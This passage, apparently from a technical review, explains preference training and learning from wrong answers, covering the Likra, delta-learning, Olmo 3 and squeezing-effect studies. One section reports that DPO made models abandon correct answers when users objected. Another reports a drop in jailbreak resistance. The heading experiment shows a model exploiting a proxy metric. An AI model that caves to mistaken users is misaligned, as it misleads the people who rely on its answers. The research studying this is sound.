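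But such an algorithm can leave out much of the language. For example, the learner that sticks to whole packs never suggests an order for 4. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm starts with wide coverage but produces some invalid strings, then gives up coverage to avoid them. They asked whether any algorithm could have wide coverage without producing invalid strings.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered the question for data drawn at random. Let K be the true language, S the training examples and G the set of strings that the trained model can produce. They ask for two things as the training set grows:

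- Consistency: G contains nothing outside K and nothing already in S.
- Breadth: G contains every string in K that is not in S.

Together these mean that G is exactly the unseen part of K. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for most collections of languages, no algorithm in a large class that includes next-token predictors can achieve both from right examples alone. The shop example suggests why. If a model could produce exactly the orders the shop would accept, its range of outputs would reveal the limit, which right examples alone cannot determine.

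If a model also receives labelled negative examples, it can achieve both consistency and breadth for any countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after pretraining, which includes negative examples, may therefore be crucial for reducing false statements without making a model's output repetitive.

A developer who can accept occasional mistakes may not need negative examples to get variety. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) argues that allowing rare invalid strings lets an algorithm learn with breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that how much error must be allowed depends on the collection. For every combination of error rate and breadth, some collection is learnable at that level and at no stricter one.

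These theorems describe a setting very different from fine-tuning. There are no prompts, and a string is either valid or invalid, so the near miss and the paragraph about ink count as equally wrong. Most of this research also ignores computing limits. A model fails the consistency test if it could produce even one invalid string, however improbable. Softmax gives every token some probability, so an ordinary language model fails unless the developer cuts off the improbable tokens. Kalavasis and colleagues set out to explain hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods, but they don't count miscalculations as hallucinations, so the £12 answer is not quite the sort of error they had in mind.

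### When do quality labels speed up learning?

Gold's theorem is about what a learner can eventually find out. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, October 2026) proves a result about how much faster a learner can estimate an unknown distribution if each sample is labeled good or bad.

The simplest case is a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre. A sample is labelled good if its probability density is above a threshold, meaning it lies within a fixed distance of the centre. The standard estimate of the centre is the average of the samples. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as much data. If the learner instead treats every label as a hard constraint, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and halving it takes only twice as much data. No method can improve on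 the 1/n rate.

Suppose a learner knows that a sample is good if it lies within 1 of the centre, but doesn't know that the centre is 5. A good sample at 4.2 means that the centre is between 3.2 and 5.2, and a good sample at 5.9 means that it is between 4.9 and 6.9. Together they place it between 4.9 and 5.2. A bad sample at 6.1 rules out everything from 5.1 to 7.1, which leaves only 4.9 to 5.1. A bad sample at 9 would rule out 8 to 10, which the good samples had already excluded. Samples near the boundary between good and bad narrow the range most.

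The constraints from good samples alone are enough to reach the faster rate in this case, for both the bell curve and the Laplace, a similar distribution with a sharper peak. Bad samples still helped in Jourdan and Flammarion's simulations, where methods that used both labels had consistently smaller errors.

The same simulations include a rough counterpart of rejection sampling followed by SFT, which discards the bad samples and averages the good ones. Its error shrank only at the slower 1/√n rate. With one unknown number, it did slightly better than averaging all the samples, but the advantage disappeared as the number of unknowns grew. In this setting, filtering loses information from both the bad samples and the labels on the good ones, since the average doesn't use the fact that each good sample passed a test.

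Bad samples become necessary if the learner doesn't know the threshold, because it then can't tell from a good label how close to the centre a sample must be. But any good sample is closer to the centre than any bad one, so the centre must lie on the good sample's side of the midpoint between the two. If the good samples are at 4.2 and 5.9 and the bad ones at 3.9 and 6.1, the centre must be between 4.9 and 5.15. Comparing every good sample with every bad one in this way restores the 1/n rate for both distributions.

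Separate labels are sometimes better than pairs, however. Jourdan and Flammarion found that for the exponential distribution, separate labels give the faster rate, while pairs give no information about the unknown parameter. If every sample falls below the threshold, separate labels are useless, but comparing two samples directly can still be informative.

The faster rate also depends on labels that are never wrong. With noisy labels and the standard smooth model of the noise, the error shrinks only at 1/√n, although the labels can still reduce it somewhat. That model uses the sigmoid function, as does direct preference optimisation (DPO). Applying it to noise-free labels does not restore the faster rate, and the estimate can settle on the wrong value. The use of labelled data is therefore not enough reason to expect the same speed-up from preference training.

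A deeper difference from language models is that in Jourdan and Flammarion's main examples, a good sample is a probable one, so the same unknown parameter controls both the samples and their labels. By contrast, the model in the pen problem initially gave the near miss a higher probability than the good answer. Correcting this kind of error is the main reason to use negative examples.

### Can a few hundred wrong answers beat thousands of right ones?

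Hamdan and Yuret (2025) tested the value of wrong answers on real language models in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* DPO trains on both answers in a pair at once, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. They therefore trained two heads, each a small set of parameters added to the same base model. The positive head learned from questions with correct answers, and the negative head from questions with incorrect ones.

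Both heads went through ordinary SFT, so the negative head became more likely to give wrong answers. The wrong answers count against an option only when the two heads are combined:

score = log p⁺(answer | question) − log p⁻(answer | question)

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities from the positive and negative heads. Hamdan and Yuret call the method Likra, for likelihood ratio. Suppose the positive head gives both pen answers a log-probability of −18, because it has learned the layout they share. If the negative head gives the good answer −21 and the near miss −16, their scores are +3 and −2, and Likra picks the good answer.

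The main test was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level. One question asks which of sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water is a compound. Hamdan and Yuret used 6,615 questions for training and a separate 1,172 for testing. For the negative head, they paired each training question with one of its wrong options, chosen at random. They also ran the experiment on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

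| Model | Test | Before fine-tuning | Correct answers only | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | ARC-Challenge | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | ARC-Challenge | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | HellaSwag | 84.6% | 83.6% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
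| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

With Mistral-7B-v0.1 on ARC-Challenge, most of the improvement came suddenly, as the number of wrong answers rose from 64 to 256. Going from 64 to 128, which took only eight more updates, raised accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers in SFT typically added less than one point.

Likra's advantage did not come simply from having more training data. When Hamdan and Yuret replaced the positive head with the untuned base model, so that all the fine-tuning used wrong answers, accuracy followed a similar curve and ended well above SFT's. Accuracy was highest when they gave the negative head's log-probability about the same weight as the positive head's.

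They measured how training each head changed the probabilities of different answers to the test questions. The positive head raised the probability of correct answers but barely lowered that of the most tempting wrong ones. The negative head made wrong answers much more probable and correct answers less probable, even though its fine-tuning included no correct answers.

Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers cannot contain the facts needed for the test. They think the base model already contained those facts, and that training on the wrong answers taught it to distinguish true statements from plausible false ones. They see this as support for a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis in which later training teaches a preference for accuracy as well as a style.

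### What the negative head might be detecting

Part of the improvement may come from the way Likra scores answers. If both heads gave perfect probabilities, Bayes' rule would turn the score into:

score = log [P(right | question, answer) / P(wrong | question, answer)] + a term that depends only on the question

The extra term is the same for every option, so Likra would rank the options by their chance of being right. The positive head alone gives the probability of an answer among right answers, which also depends on how common that answer is in general, so a familiar phrase can outrank a less familiar one that is more likely to be right. Subtracting the negative head's log-probability removes this advantage. Likra is in effect a classifier, so it's not very surprising that it does better than SFT on a multiple-choice test.

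This would also help explain the experiment's oddest result. Hamdan and Yuret trained other negative heads on answers unrelated to the question. One set paired "Which substance is a compound?" with "is playing the piano", a phrase from HellaSwag. Such answers contain no information about chemistry, yet Likra still reached about 70% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 66.3% for SFT. A head trained on mismatched answers learns to rely less on the question, so its probabilities mostly reflect how common a phrase is. Subtracting them would correct for common phrases without teaching the model anything about mistakes.

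The negative head may also have learned the style of wrong options. People who write test questions may, for example, make wrong options shorter or vaguer than the right one. HellaSwag is especially prone to this problem because a language model wrote its wrong endings, while people wrote the right ones. A negative head trained on those endings could score well partly by recognising machine-written text.

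Style cannot explain the whole improvement, though. Hamdan and Yuret trained another negative head on wrong options from ARC, but attached each one to a different question. These options would share any habits of the question writers, since they came from the same test as the plausible ones, but they helped less than wrong options that belonged to the question. The head trained on matching options must therefore have learned something about how a tempting answer relates to its question, as the near-miss idea predicts. Showing the heads the options without the questions would help measure how much of the remaining improvement comes from style.

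The results are good evidence that models can learn things from plausible wrong answers that they don't learn from SFT on right answers. They are weaker evidence about how much a developer would gain in practice. The models all date from before 2025 and have about 7 billion parameters or fewer. Both tests also supply the answers, so a model only has to choose £8 over £12, which is easier than working out £8 itself.

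Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that Likra also has no simple way to write an answer, and they suggest using it to check answers from another model. Even then, the score can mislead, because the ratio between the two heads' probabilities can be high when both are extremely low. Likra doesn't change the positive head's probabilities, so if that head wrote the answer itself, it would be just as likely to write £12 as before.

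## Can pairs of weak answers improve a stronger model?

Suppose a model already gets the pen problem right most of the time. The near miss (4 × £3 = £12) is worse than its usual answer, and the paragraph about ink is worse still. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the near miss would teach the model a mistake. But direct preference optimisation (DPO) could train it to prefer the near miss to the paragraph about ink. A developer might hope the model learns what makes the near miss better, such as attempting the sum, without copying its wrong price.

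Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, turned this hope into something they could test. They write μ(x, y) for the utility of an answer y to a prompt x, which can be human preference or anything else a developer wants to increase. The difference in utility between the chosen and the rejected answer is the quality delta. According to the hypothesis, there are natural pairs with a positive delta that meet two conditions:

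- Low absolute utility: the chosen answer is no better than what the model can already produce, so SFT on it hurts or at best doesn't help.
- Extrapolated gain: preference training on the pair improves the model beyond the utility of the chosen answer.

Taken literally, the hypothesis is true if even a few such pairs exist. A developer also needs to know whether they are easy to find and how much they improve a model.

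### Training on answers worse than the model's own

The first experiment used UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference pairs in which GPT-4 had scored answers from many models. Geng and colleagues removed all answers from models rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. The best remaining model, Vicuna-33B, was rated 1,091. They then trained two Llama models, rated 1,103 and 1,176, on the remaining answers. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

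| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT on the chosen answers lowered the larger model's score by 7.8 points, while DPO, which used the same chosen answers, raised it by 0.6. More than half of the loss came from two benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The gain from DPO is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

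In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues defined utility as the number of bold section headings in an answer, which a program can count. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for answers with bold sections. Before the experiment's training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
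| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Reversing the pairs reversed the effect, and pairs with no difference had almost no effect, so DPO alone does not explain the increase. The result is a success only by the chosen measure, however, because the trained model made almost every word a separate heading. It could learn from the pairs that more headings are better, but not how many are too many.

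The third experiment tested general quality again and met the first condition by design. On 50,000 prompts, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers as the chosen ones and the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones, so the larger model was never trained on an answer better than it could write. Training on these pairs raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The differences are again small, but all three are in the predicted direction. The labels were also noisy, since the smaller model must sometimes have written the better answer.

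### Small teachers in place of large ones

Geng and colleagues tested this in a full post-training run based on Tülu 3, an open recipe. Tülu 3's preference data came from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored the answers. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the answers. One small model wrote every chosen answer, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected one. No judge looked at the pairs. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

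| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | many models | 63.0 |

The best small-model pairs therefore matched data whose GPT-4o scoring alone had cost about $10,000. The 0.4-point lead means little, because the researchers ran their best setup with five random seeds and reported the best run, as the Tülu 3 developers had done.

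It is less clear that the pairs were weak. Qwen 3B scores slightly higher than the student on average, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, it scores 63.1 against the student's 31.2. The student's rise to 42.6 there could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. Better evidence that weak pairs help comes from tests on which the teacher scored lower than the student. On IFEval, Qwen 3B scored 64.0 and the student went from 71.3 to 78.6. On GSM8K, Llama 3B scored 75.7 and the student that learned from its pairs went from 76.0 to 81.5. Even pairs from Qwen 1.5B, which scores more than 11 points below the student on average, helped a little.

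The gains were also uneven. More than a third of the total improvement from the Qwen 3B pairs came from AlpacaEval 2, where the student's score rose from 12.2 to 36.1, about twice its teacher's. That benchmark's judge rewards style as well as substance. The student gained only 2.1 points on PopQA, which tests factual recall, and 0.8 on DROP, which tests reading and reasoning. The teacher scored far below the student on both. This suggests that the pairs taught better ways of answering more than knowledge.

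Several checks supported the recipe. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a score of 62.9. The recipe also raised another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for training on its original preference data. However, in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) got little or no benefit when they trained several other small models on pairs from two fixed sources.

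### How large a difference, and how good a chosen answer?

To vary the delta, Geng and colleagues took seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and paired them in all 21 possible ways. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Tülu's performance after DPO rose with the average delta up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve. Its average delta and that of the Qwen 3B-over-1.5B pairs are both above 0.55, which would explain why the two datasets worked about equally well even though their chosen answers clearly differed in quality (4.44 against 3.98).

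Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. Both paired chosen answers from the 72B model, the best available, with rejected answers that were nearly as good, from the 32B model in one dataset and the 14B model in the other. During training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell, an instance of likelihood displacement. The researchers suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. The same 72B answers improved the student when the rejected answers came from a model weaker than the 32B and 14B models.

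Delta size and chosen quality are hard to separate in this experiment, since a large delta requires a fairly good chosen model. Geng and colleagues therefore also grouped the datasets by chosen model and took the best result from each group. They compared these results with SFT on each model's answers:

- SFT helped only if the model that wrote the answers was stronger than the student, and the gain kept growing with that model's strength.
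- DPO helped at every level. Its gain grew until the chosen model was about as strong as the student, and improved little after that.

DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model. The comparison favours DPO somewhat, for two reasons. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been trained with SFT on answers from people and strong models, so more SFT may have helped it little. Also, for most of the models that supplied chosen answers, the DPO figure is the best result from several datasets.

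### Why two poor teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. A model here is a list of weights θ. It receives a list of random numbers x, drawn from bell curves, and answers 1 if the weighted sum θ·x is positive and 0 if it is not. The right answers come from a true set of weights, θ*. Only the direction of a model's weights affects its answers, so its accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between θ and θ*:

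accuracy = 1 − arccos(cos(θ, θ*)) / π

A cosine of 1 means that the model is always right, and a cosine of 0 means that it does no better than guessing. Two teachers label each input, and the student trains on this loss:

L = −[log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)]

The better teacher supplies y⁺ and the worse one y⁻. The loss is a stripped-down relative of DPO, with no sigmoid and no reference model. For a single input, its gradient is −(y⁺ − y⁻)x, which is zero if the teachers agree. The student therefore learns only from their disagreements. Averaged over all inputs, each update moves the student's weights in the direction of

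v = θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

where θ_c and θ_r are the weights of the chosen and rejected teachers, and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The better teacher's direction contains more of the truth than the worse teacher's does. Some of the truth is therefore left over after the subtraction, however poor both teachers are.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Let e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ be four perpendicular directions, and let the truth be e₁.

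- The chosen teacher is 0.3e₁ + 0.954e₂, which is right 60% of the time.
- The rejected teacher is 0.1e₁ + 0.995e₃, which is right 53% of the time.
- The student is 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₄, which is right 80% of the time.

The teachers' difference is v = 0.2e₁ + 0.954e₂ − 0.995e₃. After a step of 0.05 along v, the student is 0.81e₁ + 0.048e₂ − 0.050e₃ + 0.6e₄. This vector has length 1.010, so its cosine with the truth is 0.81/1.010, or about 0.802. The cosine was 0.800 before the step, so the student improved very slightly by learning from two teachers far worse than itself.

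A step of 0.5 gives 0.9e₁ + 0.477e₂ − 0.498e₃ + 0.6e₄, with length 1.283. The cosine falls to about 0.70 and the accuracy to 75%. The student now contains more of the truth, but it has taken on even more of the teachers' errors. The length depends on the squares of these errors, so their effect is tiny for a short step but outweighs the gain for a long one. In this example, any step longer than about 0.096 leaves the student worse than it started.

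The theorem turns this into a condition. If α₀, α_c and α_r are the cosines of the student and the two teachers with the truth, a short enough run of training helps when

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ × s > 0

The term s measures how closely the errors in v line up with the student's existing errors. In the example s is 0, so κ = 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. With thousands of weights, random directions are almost perpendicular, so s is usually small. Geng and colleagues consider a student that is right 80% of the time and pairs of random teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time. They calculate that at least 90% of these pairs would help the student once there are more than 2,000 weights.

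This does not prove that the rejected answers are necessary. In the example, a step of 0.05 towards the chosen teacher alone takes the student's cosine to 0.804, a little further than the pair does. If a teacher's errors have nothing to do with the student's, a short step towards any teacher that beats guessing will help. (A long run of SFT would still drag the student down towards the teacher's 60%.)

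Subtracting the rejected teacher helps if all three models share an error. Suppose both teachers also have a component of 0.8 along e₄, the direction of the student's error, and smaller errors along e₂ and e₃ to keep their length at 1. A step of 0.05 towards the chosen teacher now lowers the student's cosine to 0.786. The same step along the teachers' difference raises it to 0.803, because the shared error cancels. Language models learn from much the same text, so they probably share many errors, which may partly explain why contrast helps them.

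The warning about long steps seems to apply to language models too. Training on part of the small-model pairs usually worked slightly better for Tülu than training on all 264,806. In the heading experiment, the student went so far in the right direction that its answers became useless.

### Olmo 3 and the habits that came with the pairs

The best-known use of delta learning is in Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe using the idea to build preference data for both the models that answer directly and those that reason at length first. For the reasoning models, they generated both answers in each pair with reasoning versions of Qwen models, so that the answers would differ in the quality of their reasoning. They report that training on these pairs improved the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone had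 achieved and prepared it for reinforcement learning. They also found that it was important to stop training early.

The preference data for the 7B model that answers directly had three parts, which Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, list:

- 125,000 pairs with a chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B.
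- 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the answers of 23 open models, in a process designed to ensure a quality delta.
- 10,000 pairs from conversations with several turns.

Ettinger and colleagues found that pairs labelled by model size and pairs labelled by a judge brought complementary gains. This does not test weak data, because Qwen3-32B has more than four times as many parameters as the 7B student. Olmo 3 used the cheap labels based on model size and a large quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, but it did not need to restrict itself to poor chosen answers.

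The same data gives direct evidence that student models learn the difference between their teachers. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model that has answered a factual question correctly switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. The rate for Olmo 3 7B was about 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. Qwen3-32B switches 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training only on pairs of their answers produced a rate of 35%, and training with the preference labels reversed produced a rate of 0.6%.

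Blank and colleagues also trained 15 students on pairs from different combinations of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates. SFT on Olmo's chosen answers raised the rate by less than half as much as DPO did, so most of the effect depended on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. The researchers found no pair in which the chosen answer gave in to a mistaken user, and only 4% of the data had more than one turn. The larger model's habit must have slightly affected many ordinary answers, and DPO amplified those small effects.

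A similar problem appeared in Geng and colleagues' safety tests. Training on the Qwen 3B-over-1.5B pairs lowered Tülu's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the preferred answers came from the model that does worse on this measure. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama pairs also lowered resistance, to 82.0, even though the larger Llama is more resistant than the smaller one. The original Tülu 3 pairs lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from the prompts, which all these datasets share.

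A developer who labels pairs by their source is therefore labelling every difference between the two sources, including those that nobody has measured.

### Does the quality of the chosen answer matter more?

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) started with the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but reached a different conclusion. They argue that the quality of the chosen answers largely determines how well DPO works, and that the rejected answers matter much less. They collected five answers to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. The table shows some of their results on UltraFeedback prompts.

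| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Replacing the best chosen answers with low-ranked ones lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected answers with high-ranked ones lowered it by only 2.9. But with the rejected answers fixed, a better chosen answer also means a larger delta, so Pan and colleagues built more datasets to separate the two. With the delta held at about 3.5 on the reward model's scale, better chosen answers raised the score from 24.3 to 33.0. With identical chosen answers, increasing the delta from 1.92 to 3.54 added just 1.4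 points, and increasing it from 1.34 to 4.51 in another set added 0.8. These results are strong evidence for their view on AlpacaEval 2. Better chosen answers also helped on the other benchmarks they reported for these datasets, but by about 3 points or less.

Their theory is less convincing as an argument that chosen answers limit what a model can learn. They show that if DPO training reached the minimum of its loss, the result would be

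π_DPO(y|x) ∝ [π⁺(y|x) / π⁻(y|x)]^(1/β) × π_ref(y|x)

where π⁺ and π⁻ are the distributions from which the chosen and rejected answers come, and ∝ means "equal after rescaling to add up to 1". If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the result is exactly π⁺, so the student ends up level with the source of its chosen answers. Pan and colleagues take this as support for the idea of a ceiling.

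Other values lead past it. Suppose that answers differ only in whether they show their working. The chosen source shows it 60% of the time, the rejected source 40% and the reference model 80%. At β = 1, the odds that the trained model shows its working are

(0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) / (0.4/0.6) = 4 × 2.25 = 9

or nine to one. The model goes from 80% to 90% by learning from a source that manages only 60%, and a smaller β would take it further. This is just the sort of extrapolation that delta learning predicts. The formula works the same way for giving in to a mistaken user.

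Another of their theorems states that DPO leaves the probability of an answer unchanged if no pair could contain that answer. The proof treats each answer's probability as a separate quantity, but in a real model they all depend on the same parameters, so training on some answers changes the probabilities of others. The students that learned from answers with two and three headings later wrote 81 headings.

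Pan and colleagues also show that DPO can reduce to SFT on the chosen answers, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, when β is small and the rejected answers are random samples from the model in training. The updates that lower the probability of rejected answers then average out to zero, because the model samples each answer in proportion to its probability. In experiments that used the best answers as the chosen ones, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 35.8. Their scores on the other benchmarks differed by less than 1 point.

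The cancellation depends on using the samples without selecting among them. It fails if a developer picks out only the model's wrong answers or takes the rejected answers from a weaker model. Pan and colleagues' own results suggest that rejected answers can help in such cases. On UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO using the worst answers as rejected answers beat SFT on the same chosen answers on all five benchmarks. It scored 62.2 against 57.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and 64.8 against 61.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

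The two studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Even Pan and colleagues' low-over-worst pairs improved the student on four of the five benchmarks, with a slight loss on MMLU. The evidence is weaker for their other source of prompts, Open Assistant 2, where low-over-worst pairs brought small gains on three benchmarks but cut the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5. The delta in those pairs was only about 1 point on the reward model's scale, compared with 3.6 for UltraFeedback, which may explain the difference. Geng and colleagues did find that the quality of the chosen answers matters when the model that wrote them is much weaker than the student, as Qwen 1.5B was.

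The two studies' results conflict on whether better chosen answers keep helping once they are good enough. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, chosen answers from models much stronger than the student improved it little more than answers from a model at its own level. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising as the chosen answers improved, up to the best ones. The results also differ for rejected answers. Pan and colleagues saw only modest effects from changing them, whereas Geng and colleagues found that changing them could determine whether chosen answers from the 72B model helped or hurt.

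Differences in measurement could explain some of this. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2, one of the 11 benchmarks that Geng and colleagues average. The two studies also score quality on different scales, so a delta of 0.55 in one has no known equivalent in the other, and Pan and colleagues may never have tested a delta small enough to cause harm. Many of UltraFeedback's answers come from 2023 models, so the lower-ranked ones could be well below the student's level, where both teams expect higher-quality chosen answers to help.

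Scoring the student's own answers with the same reward model would be an easy way to test that last explanation. Pan and colleagues don't report that score, so it isn't clear which of their chosen answers were weak in Geng and colleagues' sense. If even the best ones were no better than the student's own, the disagreement about chosen quality would be real.

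## What happens inside the model when a rejected answer is pushed down?

A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability a rejected answer loses goes to other answers. A developer wants it to go to the chosen answer, or at least to equally good ones. Often it doesn't, and the chosen answer can lose probability as well.

### One update on four options

Suppose a model has four options for the next token, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. A negative update on one of them, option y, changes the scores in the direction that lowers log p_y fastest. The gradient of log p_y is 1 − p_y for y's own score and −p_i for the score of any other option i. A step of size η therefore gives:

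new z_y = z_y − η × (1 − p_y)

new z_i = z_i + η × p_i, for every other option i

Option y's score falls, and every other option's score rises in proportion to its probability, so the most probable options rise most. With η = 1, penalising D changes the four scores by +0.60, +0.30, +0.09 and −0.99. Softmax multiplies each old probability by e to the power of the change in score, which gives 1.093, 0.405, 0.098 and 0.004, and then divides each result by their total, 1.600.

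| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After penalising D | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| After penalising A | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 |

Penalising D lowers the probability of B and C far more than that of D. Option A gains 0.083, and less than a tenth of that comes from D, the option the update was meant to suppress. Penalising A instead raises the probability of every other option, and B narrowly becomes the most likely.

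For a small step, there is a simple test of which options gain. An unpenalised option i becomes more probable if

p_i + p_y > p_A² + p_B² + p_C² + p_D²

The sum on the right is larger the more the model concentrates probability on a few options, and here it is 0.458. If the penalised option is D, only A passes the test. If the penalised option is A, all the others pass, because A's probability already exceeds 0.458.

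Repeating the update on D gives probabilities of 0.775, 0.187, 0.038 and 0.0005. The push doesn't weaken as D disappears, because 1 − p_y gets closer to 1. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by contrast, the push on a token weakens as the token becomes probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a factor, σ(−m), that weakens the push, but at β = 0.1 it does so slowly. If the chosen answer's probability stays the same while the rejected answer becomes 22,000 times less probable, the push still has more than half its original strength. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), this slow weakening causes instability in models that handle both images and text when the model already gives the rejected answers low probability.

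### Why the source of a wrong answer matters

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this shift of probability towards the most probable option the squeezing effect. They proved that, in a simple softmax classifier, a negative update always lowers the probability of the penalised option and always raises that of the most probable other option. The remaining options can rise or fall, depending on the starting probabilities. The effect is strongest when probability is already concentrated and the penalised option is unlikely.

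This is one reason on-policy and off-policy negatives act differently. The model's own answers tend to consist of tokens to which it gives a high probability. At the price in the pen problem, the model gives "3" a probability of 0.27 and "2" a probability of 0.10. By the test above, a small penalty on "3" will raise "2" unless some other token holds more than half of the probability. The paragraph about ink, by contrast, probably opens with a word that the model would almost never use here. Penalising that word raises the probability of the model's most likely opening, and if that opening usually leads to £12, the near miss becomes more likely.

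On-policy negatives don't guarantee improvement, though. The update raises the probability of plausible alternatives, and on a hard question the next most plausible answer may also be wrong. This may partly explain why Xiong and colleagues found that questions on which every attempt failed were harmful in training.

In a language model, an update on one answer also affects others, because they share parameters. Ren and Sutherland write the change in log-probabilities after one step as approximately

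Δ log π = −η × A × K × G

G is the push on the training answer's scores, like the changes worked out above. K measures how strongly an update on that answer moves the scores of another answer. It is large when the model treats the two answers as similar, so their scores tend to move together. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability.

The researchers trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of many other answers to 500 of the prompts, including rephrasings, answers to different questions and scrambled words. During DPO, rephrasings of the chosen answers fell in probability more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected ones, although the training data contained neither. The models were therefore learning a contrast that extended beyond the exact wording of the training answers.

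The probability of almost everything Ren and Sutherland tracked fell. To find where the missing probability had gone, they went through the text of each chosen answer and recorded the token the model rated most likely at each step. The total log-probability of these top-rated tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Training was concentrating probability on tokens that were already likely, which may contribute to the repeated phrases that sometimes appear after preference training. The models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, and so many passes over the same pairs probably exaggerated the effect.

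As a remedy, they ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers would no longer be unlikely when the penalties began. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained with SFT on chosen answers only, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge, so training a model on its mistakes first can apparently make them easier to remove.

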